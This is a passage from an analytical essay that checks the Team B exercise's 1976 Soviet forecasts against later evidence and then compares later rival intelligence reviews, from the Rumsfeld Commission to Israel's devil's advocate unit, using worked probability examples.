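| Beam weapons | A research effort "difficult to overestimate" | A subject for research, with much less emphasis | No beam defence entered service |
| Military spending | No economic limit in the foreseeable future | From 1976, growth of 4–5% a year | Growth of about 2% a year |
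| Nuclear war | Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win one | Divided on whether they thought this attainable | Former officials said the leadership did not believe it |

The Backfire forecast was more than twice the actual number, and this error contributed to a second one about the bomber's mission. Team B knew of evidence against its view that the bomber threatened the United States. The Soviets had few tanker aircraft, their crews had little practice at refuelling, and they had not moved the planes to forward bases in the north. Agencies also disagreed about how far a Backfire could fly without refuelling. Most believed it could attack a target about 2,800 nautical miles away and return, but a new CIA analysis put the distance at 1,850 to 2,100. Team B thought this dispute didn't matter because the planes had refuelling probes. It then argued that 500 Backfires, together with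 a new, smaller strike aircraft called the Fencer, would be more than the Soviets needed for nearby targets, and that this apparent surplus was a reason to suspect a longer-range mission. With 235 Backfires instead of 500, much of that surplus disappears.

Team B did better on mobile missiles than the outcome alone suggests. It disputed the official view that the SS-16, a mobile ICBM, would remain a small programme, and it feared that the Soviets would convert the shorter-range SS-20 into an ICBM. Garthoff points out that the Soviets deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s. But Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, studied the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee, and found that in the mid-1970s the Soviets had planned to deploy about 260 SS-16s by 1985. That plan was closer to Team B's view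 than to the agencies'. The Soviets later judged the missile unsatisfactory and agreed to give it up during arms control talks. The agencies had expected them to forgo the mobile version if there was an arms agreement, so their forecast was closer to the outcome.

Air defence estimates are harder to score because the air defence panel asked how many American bombers would get through, and no attack ever tested the answer. Garthoff considers Soviet defences ineffective against America's strategic bombers, as the agencies did at the time. He thinks Moscow's heavy spending on these defences puzzled analysts because they considered only bombers from the United States, while Soviet planners also had to worry about aircraft based in Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Some American analysts explained the spending by supposing that the SA-5, a high-altitude air-defence missile, must secretly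 work against ballistic missiles. Team B favoured this explanation, which Garthoff says was wrong.

The claim about beam weapons was hardly a forecast. Team B wrote about lasers and charged-particle beams that might destroy missiles in flight, but it gave no date or number. It judged that the research effort was difficult to overestimate, which would be compatible with almost any amount of research. Garthoff replies that this judgment was itself an overestimate.

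On military spending, Team B had good evidence but drew a poor conclusion from it. Someone who had seen the Soviet budget for 1970 reported that it was twice as large as American intelligence had believed. The agencies accepted the correction and concluded that they had been wrong by this much for 10 to 12 years. Team B took the larger budget as proof that the military had an almost absolute first claim on Soviet resources, and predicted that economic limits were unlikely to affect strategic forces in the foreseeable future. But a heavier burden could equally have made a slowdown more likely. By Garthoff's account, Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending and did not speed it up again for nine years.

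The agencies missed the slowdown too. From 1976 to 1983 they estimated that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4 to 5% a year. In 1982 CIA analysts found that it had grown by only about 2% a year since 1976, and that weapons purchases had barely grown. Over seven years, growth of 4.5% a year makes a budget 36% larger, while growth of 2% makes it 15% larger.

### The missing submarine detector

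Team B's treatment of submarines shows how it handled missing evidence. American missile submarines would have been the hardest part of the US nuclear force for the Soviets to attack. Navies usually find submarines by sound, but the Soviets were also studying other signs, such as magnetic disturbances and surface wakes. In 1975 the agencies judged that the Soviets had little potential to find and track submarines in the open ocean within ten years.

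Several of Team B's objections to this judgment were sensible. American intelligence knew little about Soviet basic research in the field, the United States had done little comparable work, and the navy kept tight control of much of the evidence. The agencies usually hedged their long-range forecasts, so it was unusual for them to flatly rule something out for ten years. Team B recommended a thorough review by scientists with no stake in the result, and said that until then nobody could confidently say more about the odds than that they were not zero.

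But Team B also wrote that, given the size of the Soviet effort, the absence of a deployed system was "difficult to understand". It treated the failure to find one as a hint that the Soviets might have "in fact, deployed some operational non-acoustic systems" and might soon deploy more.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the Soviets have deployed a new detector, and that American intelligence would miss such a detector half the time. Out of 1,000 cases like this, 200 involve a real detector, and the analyst sees nothing in 100 of those. The analyst also sees nothing in the 800 cases without a detector. A detector exists in 100 of these 900 cases, so seeing nothing lowers the probability from 20% to 11%. If American intelligence would miss the detector 95% of the time, the probability falls only to 19%.

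Poor intelligence can therefore make the lack of a sighting almost worthless as evidence, and Team B's complaint was reasonable to that extent. But the lack of a sighting would make a hidden system more likely only if a failed programme left more visible traces than a successful one, and Team B gave no reason to think so. Air Force intelligence had made an argument similar to Team B's about the pause in missile tests in 1958 and 1959.

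### Missile accuracy

The argument about accuracy was the most technical in the whole exercise and probably the most important for policy. American ICBMs stood in concrete silos that only a very close nuclear explosion would destroy. Analysts measure accuracy by the median miss distance, the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the warheads land. If a warhead destroys any silo within a certain distance, the lethal radius, then the chance that one warhead destroys its target is

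1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ median miss distance)²)

When the two distances are equal, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 50%. Because the formula squares the ratio, modest changes in accuracy can greatly change the chance of destroying the silo. With an assumed lethal radius of 300 m and a median miss distance of 470 m, the ratio is 0.64 and its square is 0.41. Half raised to the power 0.41 is 0.75, so the warhead has about a 25% chance of destroying the silo.

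The next table does the same for the distances in Podvig's study. It leaves out missiles that fail in flight and differences between warheads, and treats the two warheads as independent.

| Median miss distance | Whose figure, and for which missiles | Chance with one warhead | Chance with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650–700 m | Soviet records, first missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 12–14% | 22–26% |
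| 470 m | The agencies in 1974, same missiles | 25% | 43% |
| 400 m | The agencies after 1976, same missiles | 32% | 54% |
| 350–430 m | Soviet records, improved versions first tested in 1977 | 29–40% | 49–64% |
| 280 m | The agencies' 1974 projection for the early 1980s | 55% | 80% |
| 220 m | The agencies' highest rating of the improved versions | 72% | 92% |

The official figure of 470 m already overstated the accuracy of the Soviet missiles. Anderson, Teller and Latter had all pressed the agencies to take the possibility of greater accuracy more seriously, but a better-informed critic would have told them to assume less. Garthoff says the agencies tended to underestimate Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s. Podvig's records indicate that the agencies overestimated it for the missiles the Soviets began to deploy in 1974, and the records are better evidence because they come from the Soviet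 side.

Soviet engineers recorded a maximum error, which Podvig converted into a median by dividing by 2.3. He also had results from individual flight tests, which suggested a median miss of about 400 m for the improved missiles. The tests covered about 6,300 km, but a missile would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000 km to reach an American silo. Missiles generally become less accurate over longer distances, so the median miss in wartime may have been larger.

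The official estimates of Soviet missile accuracy moved in the wrong direction after 1976, possibly in part because of the B Team panel on accuracy, one of the two technical panels whose work the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence praised. According to Podvig, the agencies at first contested the panel's conclusions, but from then on they generally assumed a median miss of about 400 m instead of 470 m. Garthoff denies that Team B was responsible and attributes the higher accuracy ratings to Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978, which went better than American analysts had expected.

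The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Garthoff refers to tests of the improved missiles, which would explain why analysts estimated the accuracy of those missiles at 220 to 280 m. The tests do not obviously explain why analysts also changed the figure for the older missiles, and the panel may well have had some influence on that change. However, Podvig shows only that the change came after the panel's report, and he does not consider a change from 470 to 400 m very significant in itself.

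If the panel did persuade the agencies, a real exchange of views between specialists made the estimate less accurate, moving it from about 200 m too low to about 270 m too low. That would count against the view that good procedure produces accurate results. Debate between well-informed people could not make up for the fact that neither side had any data on the guidance systems of two of the newest missiles.

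The larger error was in timing. In 1974 the agencies expected the next generation of missiles, with a median miss of 280 m, to arrive in the early 1980s. When the Soviets began testing improved versions of their existing missiles in October 1977, American analysts apparently mistook them for the new generation arriving early. The Soviets decided to develop the missiles that achieved a median miss of 220 m only in 1983, and deployed them in 1988.

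By 1981 the agencies were reporting that the Soviet Union could destroy 75 to 80% of American missile silos by aiming two warheads at each, and that this would rise to about 90% by the mid-1980s. American politicians called the years of supposed danger a "window of vulnerability". Podvig recalculated the threat from the Soviet figures and concluded that the Soviet Union had barely reached the capability described in 1981 by 1991.

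### Fighting and winning a nuclear war

Team B's central claim was that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. In the 1976 NIE, the agencies agreed that the Soviets were trying to build forces that would leave them better off than the United States if war came, but did not say in the main text whether Soviet leaders considered this goal realistic. In separate dissents, the State Department's analysts said Soviet leaders did not think it was realistic, and the military intelligence services said they did.

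The best direct evidence comes from interviews that a Pentagon contractor, BDM, conducted with former Soviet officers, analysts and weapons officials around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published and summarised the BDM study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Most of the evidence from the interviews contradicts Team B. In 1968 a Soviet defence ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. The official position was still that the country could survive one, but according to the interviews no one in the leadership believed it. At a command exercise in 1972, briefers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of industry. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader,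 trembled when he had to push the button and asked whether it was definitely an exercise.

Those figures also bear on civil defence. Team B saw no reason why the Soviets should not achieve their goal of keeping casualties to an acceptable level, which it understood to be under 10 million. It complained, fairly, that it knew of no serious study behind the agencies' doubts. The CIA had already begun to re-examine the subject, and its later studies provided casualty figures. The agencies' March 1980 estimate put immediate deaths at about 85 million with little or no preparation, 60 million if people filled the urban shelters, and 15 million if the Soviets had also evacuated the cities.

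Other parts of the interviews support Team B. The officials said the Soviet Union had sought superiority, especially in the number of ICBMs. Soviet military leaders had also wanted to be able to strike first if they saw the United States preparing to attack, and this remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Team B had written that the Soviets would be ready to do this. American officials came to play down the possibility. BDM's analysts considered this a dangerous mistake, because an American move meant to guard against a Soviet strike could have provoked one in a crisis.

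However, the officials described nearly the opposite motive to the one Team B proposed. Team B had dismissed Soviet insecurity as a largely American notion and described the Russian outlook as confident and aggressive. Nearly everyone BDM interviewed said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike.

Retired officers have reason to remember their own side as defensive, and BDM's analysts acknowledged that memories are selective and fade. Podvig's documents are a useful check on those memories because officials wrote them for other purposes. He found that Soviet planners had concentrated on missiles that could survive an attack and still be launched. They hardened silos and electronics, worked on mobile missiles, and built warning and command systems for retaliation. Team B could have answered that a force able to survive an attack is also useful for fighting a war,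 and that Soviet thinking combined the two aims.

That answer is less convincing for what the Soviets didn't do. In 1980 they shelved a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy. Podvig thinks they probably wouldn't have done so if they had been seeking the ability to destroy American silos. In 1979 about 40% of their own silos still had little protection.

*Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, Pipes's 1986 defence in the magazine *Commentary*, gives a further reason for caution about inferring beliefs from preparations. Pipes recalled that a senior American official, when asked about winning a nuclear war, said that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail deserved impeachment. Pipes took this as evidence that the United States had moved away from the doctrine of mutual destruction. But an official can think it a duty to prepare for a war without expecting anyone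 to win it. If that was true of American officials, Soviet preparations were weak evidence that Soviet leaders expected to win.

A defender of Team B could also argue that its warnings, and the American build-up that followed, prevented the dangers it foresaw. For some forecasts, such as a Soviet challenge to the West in the early 1980s, this is hard to rule out. The Soviets did invade Afghanistan in 1979, as one might expect if their caution was fading. But they held back from invading Poland in 1980 and 1981, and in 1981 their intelligence services began an unprecedented alert for a surprise attack by the West. The argument cannot explain most of the technical errors. The older Soviet missiles were already in service when the panel judged their accuracy, and the slowdown in spending had already begun. The Soviets had also settled on a plan around 1970 for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by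 the early 1980s, and intended to stay at that level for the rest of the decade.

The interviews suggest an explanation for the build-up that neither side had taken seriously. Former officials told BDM that the defence industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for, including some they did not want. Design bureaus competed to build missiles for the same mission, and when someone proposed building fewer, industry officials objected that this would cause unemployment. Podvig found some support for this in the documents. The Soviets chose to build three different multiple-warhead missiles in the same years largely to satisfy the design bureaus and save money on converting silos.

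If this is right, Team B and the agencies shared a mistake. Both assumed that the size of the Soviet arsenal revealed the leaders' purpose, and they argued over whether that purpose was deterrence or victory. A contest between two teams is unlikely to expose an assumption that both make. Garthoff wrote that the situation in 1976 had called for a more imaginative "Team C". But it is not settled that industry determined the size of Soviet forces. Andrew Marshall, who had briefed Team B in 1976 and whose Pentagon office later sponsored the interviews, was not persuaded.

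### What the agencies adopted and later withdrew

The National Institute for Public Policy credits Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. Interest inside the government lasted. In October 1986 a senior member of the National Intelligence Council sent the *Commentary* article to all the officers who managed the estimates, predicting that most of them would find it "fascinating reading". Garthoff, however, thinks Team B's direct effect was small. He thinks it encouraged Air Force intelligence, which already agreed with it, and made some of the CIA's statements about Soviet aims more equivocal.

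The official estimates did become more pessimistic. In 1974 the CIA's drafters doubted that Soviet leaders had firmly decided to seek clear superiority. In December 1976 they wrote that the leaders hoped their strategic forces would "give them more latitude" to pursue their goals abroad, which was close to what the military services had said in dissent two years earlier. In a separate estimate in January 1977, the agencies acknowledged offering a "more ominous interpretation". Podvig sees Team B's influence in this change. But the military services had been pressing the same view since 1974, and Soviet forces had kept growing, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to Team B.

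The main text of the March 1980 estimate returned to "approximate nuclear parity". The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, wrote much of that estimate himself, and the military services dissented from the whole volume. By the end of that year the two sides disagreed so much that they issued one estimate with two complete sets of key judgments.

Around 1976 and 1977, the agencies also began comparing the forces each country would have left after a nuclear first strike. Paul Nitze, one of Team B's advisers, had argued for this kind of comparison in a journal article in January 1976. The comparison made the Soviets look stronger than they were, partly because American analysts believed that Soviet silos could withstand at least 5,000 pounds per square inch. According to Podvig, the strongest could withstand 1,500. The agencies dropped the comparison in 1981.

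The agencies gave up the window of vulnerability more slowly. In 1978 they had estimated that American silos would become vulnerable by 1980 or 1981, and in the estimate for 1984 and 1985 they moved the date to the early 1990s. In 1985 they also raised their estimate of the median miss distance of the SS-19, one of the improved missiles, from about 220 m to about 390 m, which is within the range in the Soviet records. By then the United States was already committed to a new ICBM, the MX, in large part because of the prediction that the agencies were now withdrawing.

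## How did later rival assessments in intelligence turn out?

Within a few years of the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991, American officials were having a similar argument about North Korea, Iran and Iraq. Some people from the 1976 exercise took part in this argument too.

### Missile threats to the United States

In late 1995 the intelligence agencies completed NIE 95-19, an estimate of missile threats to North America. They judged that in the next 15 years no country besides the declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile that could threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states. Senators heard at an Intelligence Committee hearing the next year that some in the Clinton administration had used the estimate as grounds for deferring a missile defence system. Several members of Congress accused the analysts of bending their views to suit the policy.

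Congress required the director of central intelligence, by then John Deutch, to have a panel from outside the government review the estimate. Deutch chose Robert Gates, a former director, to lead the panel. The other six members included the physicist Sidney Drell, former officials who had served presidents of both parties, and Jasper Welch, the air force general who had advised Team B.

According to the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), the public version of the review, the panel unanimously found no sign that politics had influenced the analysts. It also accepted their main conclusion that the United States was unlikely to face an ICBM that a Third World country had developed and tested itself before 2010, and it found the evidence for this stronger than the analysts had shown. China had needed more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs. Any country would have to test such a missile in the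 open, usually for several years, and even a country that bought the parts abroad would struggle to fit them together. The agencies had much of this technical material in their background files but left it out of the estimate.

The panel harshly criticized the rest, saying that the analysts had finished in haste and that it was "foolish from every possible perspective" to pay so little attention to Alaska and Hawaii. It also found their reasoning inconsistent. They had dismissed ICBMs as too difficult technically, and so had barely considered why a government might want one. But they had dismissed cruise missiles launched near the American coast, which were technically feasible, because they could not see why anyone would want to use them. The panel recommended a standing red team of inventive technical people who would look for ways an adversary might threaten the country sooner than 2010.

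Congress's auditors at the GAO reviewed the same estimate and objected in *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996) that the agencies had stated their main judgment with 100% certainty, despite the caveats and intelligence gaps noted in their own text. This objection is compatible with the Gates panel's view, since a strong case can still fall short of certainty.

Congress had also created the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States and entitled it to the full cooperation of the intelligence agencies. Congressional leaders of both parties nominated its nine members, and the director of central intelligence appointed them. Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defence, was chairman. The members included both Paul Wolfowitz, once an adviser to Team B, and Richard Garwin, a physicist and long-standing critic of missile defence, so it was harder to say that this group represented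 only one segment of opinion.

The Commission's members were nevertheless unanimous. In the *Executive Summary of the Report*, published in July 1998, they wrote that North Korea and Iran would be able to inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the capability, and Iraq within ten. The United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. On 31 August North Korea launched a rocket over Japan. American analysts acknowledged in their 1999 estimate, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, that they had not known the rocket had a third stage. They also took the Commission's recommendations into account, and their forecast became more alarming.

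North Korea launched long-range rockets that failed in 2006 and 2009, and it first put a satellite into orbit in December 2012. It first tested an ICBM in July 2017, and that November it tested one with enough range to reach the whole United States. Iran launched a satellite in 2009 but had not tested an ICBM by the end of 2015.

| Source | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 estimate | No new country will have a missile that can reach the 48 states or Canada by 2010 | Correct |
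| Gates panel, 1996 | A Third World country is unlikely to have developed and tested an ICBM that threatens the US before 2010 | None had |
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | North Korea and Iran could do major damage within about five years of a decision, Iraq within ten | Depends on when they decided |
| 1999 estimate | By 2015 the US will face ICBM threats "most likely" from North Korea, "probably" from Iran, "possibly" from Iraq | North Korea's first test came two years late; Iran and Iraq tested none |

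The Commission's forecast is hard to score because it was about what these countries could do. The agencies in 1995 and the Gates panel had judged what was likely to happen by a fixed date, which also depends on whether a government decides to build the missile and whether the work goes well. The Commission and the agencies could therefore both have been right. For example, if there is a 30% chance that a country decides by 2005 to build an ICBM, and a 20% chance that it then succeeds within five years, the country could have an ICBM by 2010, but the chance that it gets one this way is only 6%.

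The condition also made the Commission's estimate hard to disprove, because nobody outside Pyongyang knows when North Korea decided. If the decision came in 2012, five years was a good estimate. But the members also wrote that North Korea and Iran were "even now" pursuing missiles that would threaten American territory directly. A reader would naturally start the five years in 1998 and expect a threat by about 2003. The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* calls the report "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise". That is a fairer judgement of how people read the report than of its literal wording. *Rumsfeld Reprise?* also credits the report with helping to end the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement limiting missile defences, from which the United States withdrew in 2002.

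The Commission was right that the agencies could miss something important, as the hidden third stage soon showed. The Gates panel had made much the same point when it asked for a red team, but it kept that point separate from its judgment of what was likely.

### Iraq and al-Qaida

Rumsfeld returned to the Pentagon as secretary of defence in 2001, with Wolfowitz as his deputy. In July 2002, as the administration considered war with Iraq, Wolfowitz told his special assistant to look again at the agencies' reports of contacts between Iraq and al-Qaida and to brief Rumsfeld. Two analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service, helped to write the briefing while on loan to the Pentagon's policy office under Douglas Feith. The three authors collected no intelligence themselves but could read existing reports, including raw ones.

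Many official analysts assumed that Iraq's secular government and Islamic extremists would not cooperate. Wolfowitz wanted to know how the reports looked without that assumption, which was a reasonable question. One of the borrowed analysts also had grounds to think that some of her colleagues were not open to the idea of such cooperation. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy gives its account in *Comments on a Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007). Early in 2002 she found a CIA report that Osama bin Laden had asked for and received training from an Iraqi service. When she urged that the underlying reports go to all the agencies, a senior military analyst replied that this "would be playing into the hands of people like Wolfowitz".

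In a memo of 25 July, "Iraq and al-Qaida: Making the Case", she argued that intelligence judgments do not require the standard of proof that a court would demand, and that the agencies should therefore find Iraq complicit in supporting al-Qaida. She was right about the standard, but her conclusion does not follow, because analysts who don't require proof still have to weigh the evidence on both sides. She also attributed the gaps in the evidence to Iraq's need for secrecy, but that need was not evidence of a relationship, just as secrecy had not been evidence of the submarine detector that Team B failed to find.

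The briefing included the line "Intelligence indicates cooperation in all categories; mature, symbiotic relationship". One of the "known" contacts it listed was an April 2001 meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohammed Atta, who later led the September 11 hijackers. Czech intelligence had reported the meeting, but in June 2002 the CIA had already described the reporting on it as contradictory.

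At first the argument went much as the designers of the 1976 exercise would have wanted. Rumsfeld heard the briefing on 8 August, and Wolfowitz wrote to the authors that day that the goal was "not to produce a consensus product, but rather to scrub one another's arguments". A DIA analyst answered the memo's 26 points one by one and disagreed with more than half of them. On 15 August the policy staff briefed George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, but left out a slide about "fundamental problems" in how the agencies were assessing the information. Five days later they met analysts from several agencies and pointed out reports that the agencies' published analysis had not used. The CIA made small changes to a draft paper and offered to record the remaining disagreements in footnotes. The policy staff declined, arguing that a policy office should not footnote an intelligence report.

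In September the staff presented the briefing at the White House to the deputy national security adviser and the vice president's chief of staff. They put the critical slide back in. They did not make the changes discussed at the August meeting or present the agencies' answers. Tenet did not know about the briefing.

The Defense Department's acting inspector general, Thomas Gimble, reported on the episode in February 2007, after his office had interviewed 72 people. He told senators, in the hearing published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008), that the work was legal and authorised but "inappropriate". The staff who did it had not clearly shown how far they differed from the consensus of the intelligence agencies, and had sometimes presented their work as an intelligence product. He found that the underlying intelligence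 only partly supported their conclusions. Gimble did not object to staff telling Rumsfeld or Tenet that they disagreed with the CIA, but he thought decision makers at the White House briefing should have heard both positions.

The policy office rejected this finding in a January 2007 reply to the draft report. It said that Wolfowitz and Rumsfeld had ordered the work, that every version was marked "draft", and that the staff were criticising the agencies' analysis, not producing a rival intelligence assessment. It also argued that the officials who heard the briefing already received the agencies' reports and must have known that the staff disagreed with them. The office thought the inspector general would discourage the hard questioning that investigators had called for after the September 11 attacks. It added that Tenet himself had told Congress of "solid reporting" of senior contacts between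 Iraq and al-Qaida over a decade.

Parts of this are persuasive. The staff asked a legitimate question, and by the policy office's account, a unanimous Senate committee report in 2004 found that policymakers' questions had improved some of the CIA's work. The office is also right that the briefing did not claim that Iraq and al-Qaida had carried out attacks together. But even if the people at the White House briefing knew that the CIA disagreed, they may not have known that a DIA analyst had rejected more than half the points in the memo behind the briefing, or why. Calling the work a critique also does not explain why one slide was headed "Findings". Senator Carl Levin's office points out in *Levin Releases Newly Declassified Pentagon Inspector General Report on Intelligence Assessment Activities* (2007) that the briefing's title began "Assessing the Relationship".

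The agencies proved closer to the truth. Czech intelligence abandoned its report about Prague in 2006, and Gimble told the senators that later evidence showed the meeting never took place. Captured documents and interrogations of Saddam Hussein and two former aides confirmed that his government had not been cooperating directly with al-Qaida before the invasion, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted by In These Times in 2007. *DoD Report on Captured Iraqi Documents* (Aftergood, 2008) describes a larger study that also found no direct connection, though it found strong evidence of Iraqi links to other terrorism. Iraq's government was evidently willing to deal with terrorists, so it was fair to question the agencies' assumption. But the staff had put far too much weight on the answer they preferred.

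The effect on the decision to invade in March 2003 is much harder to measure. Levin, who had led his own inquiry, argued that the administration used the assessment to make its public case for war. Vice President Cheney continued to say that Atta might have met an Iraqi officer, although the CIA did not believe it. But senior officials were interested in a link before the staff wrote anything, and Wolfowitz had asked Feith about it in January 2002. An assessment that supports what officials already suspect may make them more confident without changing what they do.

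### Was bin Laden in the compound?

The agencies' reputation suffered more from their mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, another part of the case for war. Michael Morell, who had worked on that question, was a senior CIA official in 2011, when analysts suspected that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Morell put the probability at 60%. Iraq had made him wary of drawing large conclusions from partial evidence.

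Other estimates varied widely. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, report that the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden estimated 95%, most people were near 80%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%. They attribute the lowest figure to a red team of analysts told to question the evidence. Accounts differ on who was behind that figure. According to the blog emptywheel (2011), which relays the journalist Bob Woodward's account, Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, gave 40% at a White House meeting.

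In the journalist Peter Bergen's account, told in WHYY's *Obama's decision-making on bin-Laden raid*, the administration assembled military and intelligence experts after the navy's commandos had rehearsed the raid. It asked them for every reason to think that bin Laden was not there, and for everything that could go wrong. The first request was for a one-sided estimate. The second was for a list of dangers, where one-sidedness does little harm because planners can check each item and prepare for it.

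President Obama complained that his advisers were giving him "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", and said the odds were about 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that there was a logical way to combine the numbers. Imagine two urns of marbles, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who picks an urn at random and then draws a marble has a 60% chance of drawing red, because

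½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.60

In the same way, a decision maker who finds several estimates equally credible should act on their average. The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. More credible estimates should count for more. Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount the red team's figure because its members had instructions to be sceptical. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Treatment of the four estimates | Combined probability |
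|---|---|
| All count equally | 69% |
| The 40% counts half as much as the others | 73% |
| Leave out the 40% | 78% |
| Leave out the 40% and the 95% | 70% |

The last row is included because people outside the red team may also have been biased. The analyst who gave the 95% estimate had been working on the hunt, and Friedman and Zeckhauser note that some people thought this analyst was reading the evidence too hopefully. If a president discounts both the highest and lowest estimates, his overall estimate barely changes.

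Another way to use a biased estimate is to correct for the bias. If a team tries to refute the case and still puts the chance at 40%, the case must be fairly strong. The president would learn more from this if he knew how low such teams' estimates usually are. The same reasoning applies to the invented panel of hawks in the discussion of Team B.

Averaging makes sense only if the estimators have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that one country will attack another. One discovers secret arms imports and raises the figure to 30%. The other discovers unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. Anyone who knew both facts should go higher than either analyst. If the two discoveries are independent evidence, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability) gives 84%, whereas the average is 35%. A second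 team that finds new evidence can therefore change an estimate substantially. By Morell's account, everyone in 2011 was looking at much the same material, so the red team could offer a different reading of the evidence but little new information.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also think analysts should say how much an estimate might change if they waited for more information. In one situation, another month of surveillance would probably move an estimate of 60% to 90% or 20%, while in another it would hardly change the estimate. The president has a much better reason to wait in the first situation, but he cannot tell which one he is in from a spread of opinions between 40% and 95%.

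*The Point Of Probabilities* disputes their reading of the president's remark, that Obama had concluded the odds were 50/50. On this view, he had recognised that he would have to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. If so, combining the estimates would have given him a tidier number without helping him much.

Obama ordered the raid, and on 2 May 2011 American forces found and killed bin Laden in the compound. This does not prove the red team wrong, because something with a 40% chance happens fairly often, and a single success is only 2.4 times as probable if the chance was 95% as it is if the chance was 40%. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in a later paper that the raid's success also does not prove it was a reasonable risk. The red team at least did no visible harm. The people who heard its estimate knew why it was low and heard the higher ones too.

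### Israel's devil's advocate unit

The October 1973 war also surprised Israel's intelligence service. Afterward, Israeli military intelligence set up a permanent devil's advocate unit, whose officers write papers arguing against the prevailing assessment. Colby's staff in Washington had designed something similar, but it was never used, so the Israeli unit gives some idea of how a permanent challenger works.

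On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* gives the account of the unit's head, who warned in writing on 21 and 26 September that Hamas might attack. By this account, the warnings were "widely distributed among all decision-makers" in the military and the government. The officer also presented the argument at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment session on 26 September, and the next day at a weekly discussion attended by the head of military intelligence.

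The unit did what it was created to do, and it had direct access to senior people, which many challengers lack. Those senior people did not change their assessment in time, and the attack came 11 days after the unit's second note.

Whether they should have done so because of these warnings depends partly on how often the unit raised alarms. A unit whose job is to contradict reassuring assessments will produce warnings in quiet times too. Suppose senior officers think there is a 2% chance of a major attack in any given month, and the unit gives a warning in 90% of the months when an attack is coming and in 50% of the others. In 10,000 months, it would give 180 correct warnings and 4,900 false ones, so a warning would raise the probability of an attack only to about 3.5%. Warnings from an analyst who rarely raised the alarm would be much more informative. If the analyst warned before half of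 all attacks and in only 1% of other months, a warning would raise the probability to about 51%.

Even a 3.5% chance of attack might have justified precautions, since moving some troops to the border is a small burden compared with the damage an attack would do. The numbers are invented, but they help explain how officers could read a correct warning and treat it as routine.

The unit's official role cannot be the whole explanation, because Israeli commanders also dismissed people who had no such role. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, told senior officers that Hamas's plan was no longer "only on paper", in an email quoted by the American research organisation IDA. A lieutenant colonel answered such warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." According to Lawfare, a report associated with Unit 8200 had also warned that Hamas planned to take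 between 200 and 250 hostages. Junior intelligence officers say they told their superiors about the report, without effect.

Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, conclude that senior officials ignored analysts' warnings, and that paying more attention to them would probably have done much to contain the conflict. Their conclusion is plausible, but they wrote knowing which warnings had been right. An officer in September 2023 would have had to distinguish those from warnings that later came to nothing. Still, the sergeant's warning deserved an investigation, whatever people thought of the devil's advocate, because it described a specific plan that other analysts could compare with what Hamas was doing.

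### What separated the useful reviews from the harmful one

The most accurate reviews were not the most influential. The Israeli unit changed little even though it was right, while the Pentagon staff's mistaken conclusions reached the White House. The table compares the conditions each group worked under.

| Review | Could the reviewers endorse the official view? | Did decision makers hear the official side too? |
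|---|---|---|
| Gates panel | Yes, and they mostly did | Yes |
| Rumsfeld Commission | Yes | Yes, in the agencies' own estimates |
| Pentagon policy staff | In principle, but their task was to criticise it | Not at the September briefing |
| Abbottabad red team | No, by most accounts | Yes |
| Israeli devil's advocate | Not while playing the role | Yes |

The Gates panel is the best example of a useful review. Its members were free to say that the estimate was right, and they did, which made their criticisms more credible. They also explained where the reasoning was weak, so the agencies could fix it without abandoning a sound conclusion. The Commission helped by asking what the agencies might miss, but it worded its answer so that readers could easily mistake a possibility for a forecast.

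The Abbottabad red team and the Pentagon staff both offered a slanted reading of existing evidence. The red team's slant did little damage because its audience knew about it and heard the other estimates at the same time. In 2002, White House officials at the final briefing heard only the Pentagon staff. Under the 1976 rules on written comments, they would also have received the DIA's answers to the 26 points. Officials who wanted a war might have ignored those answers, but they would have known about them.

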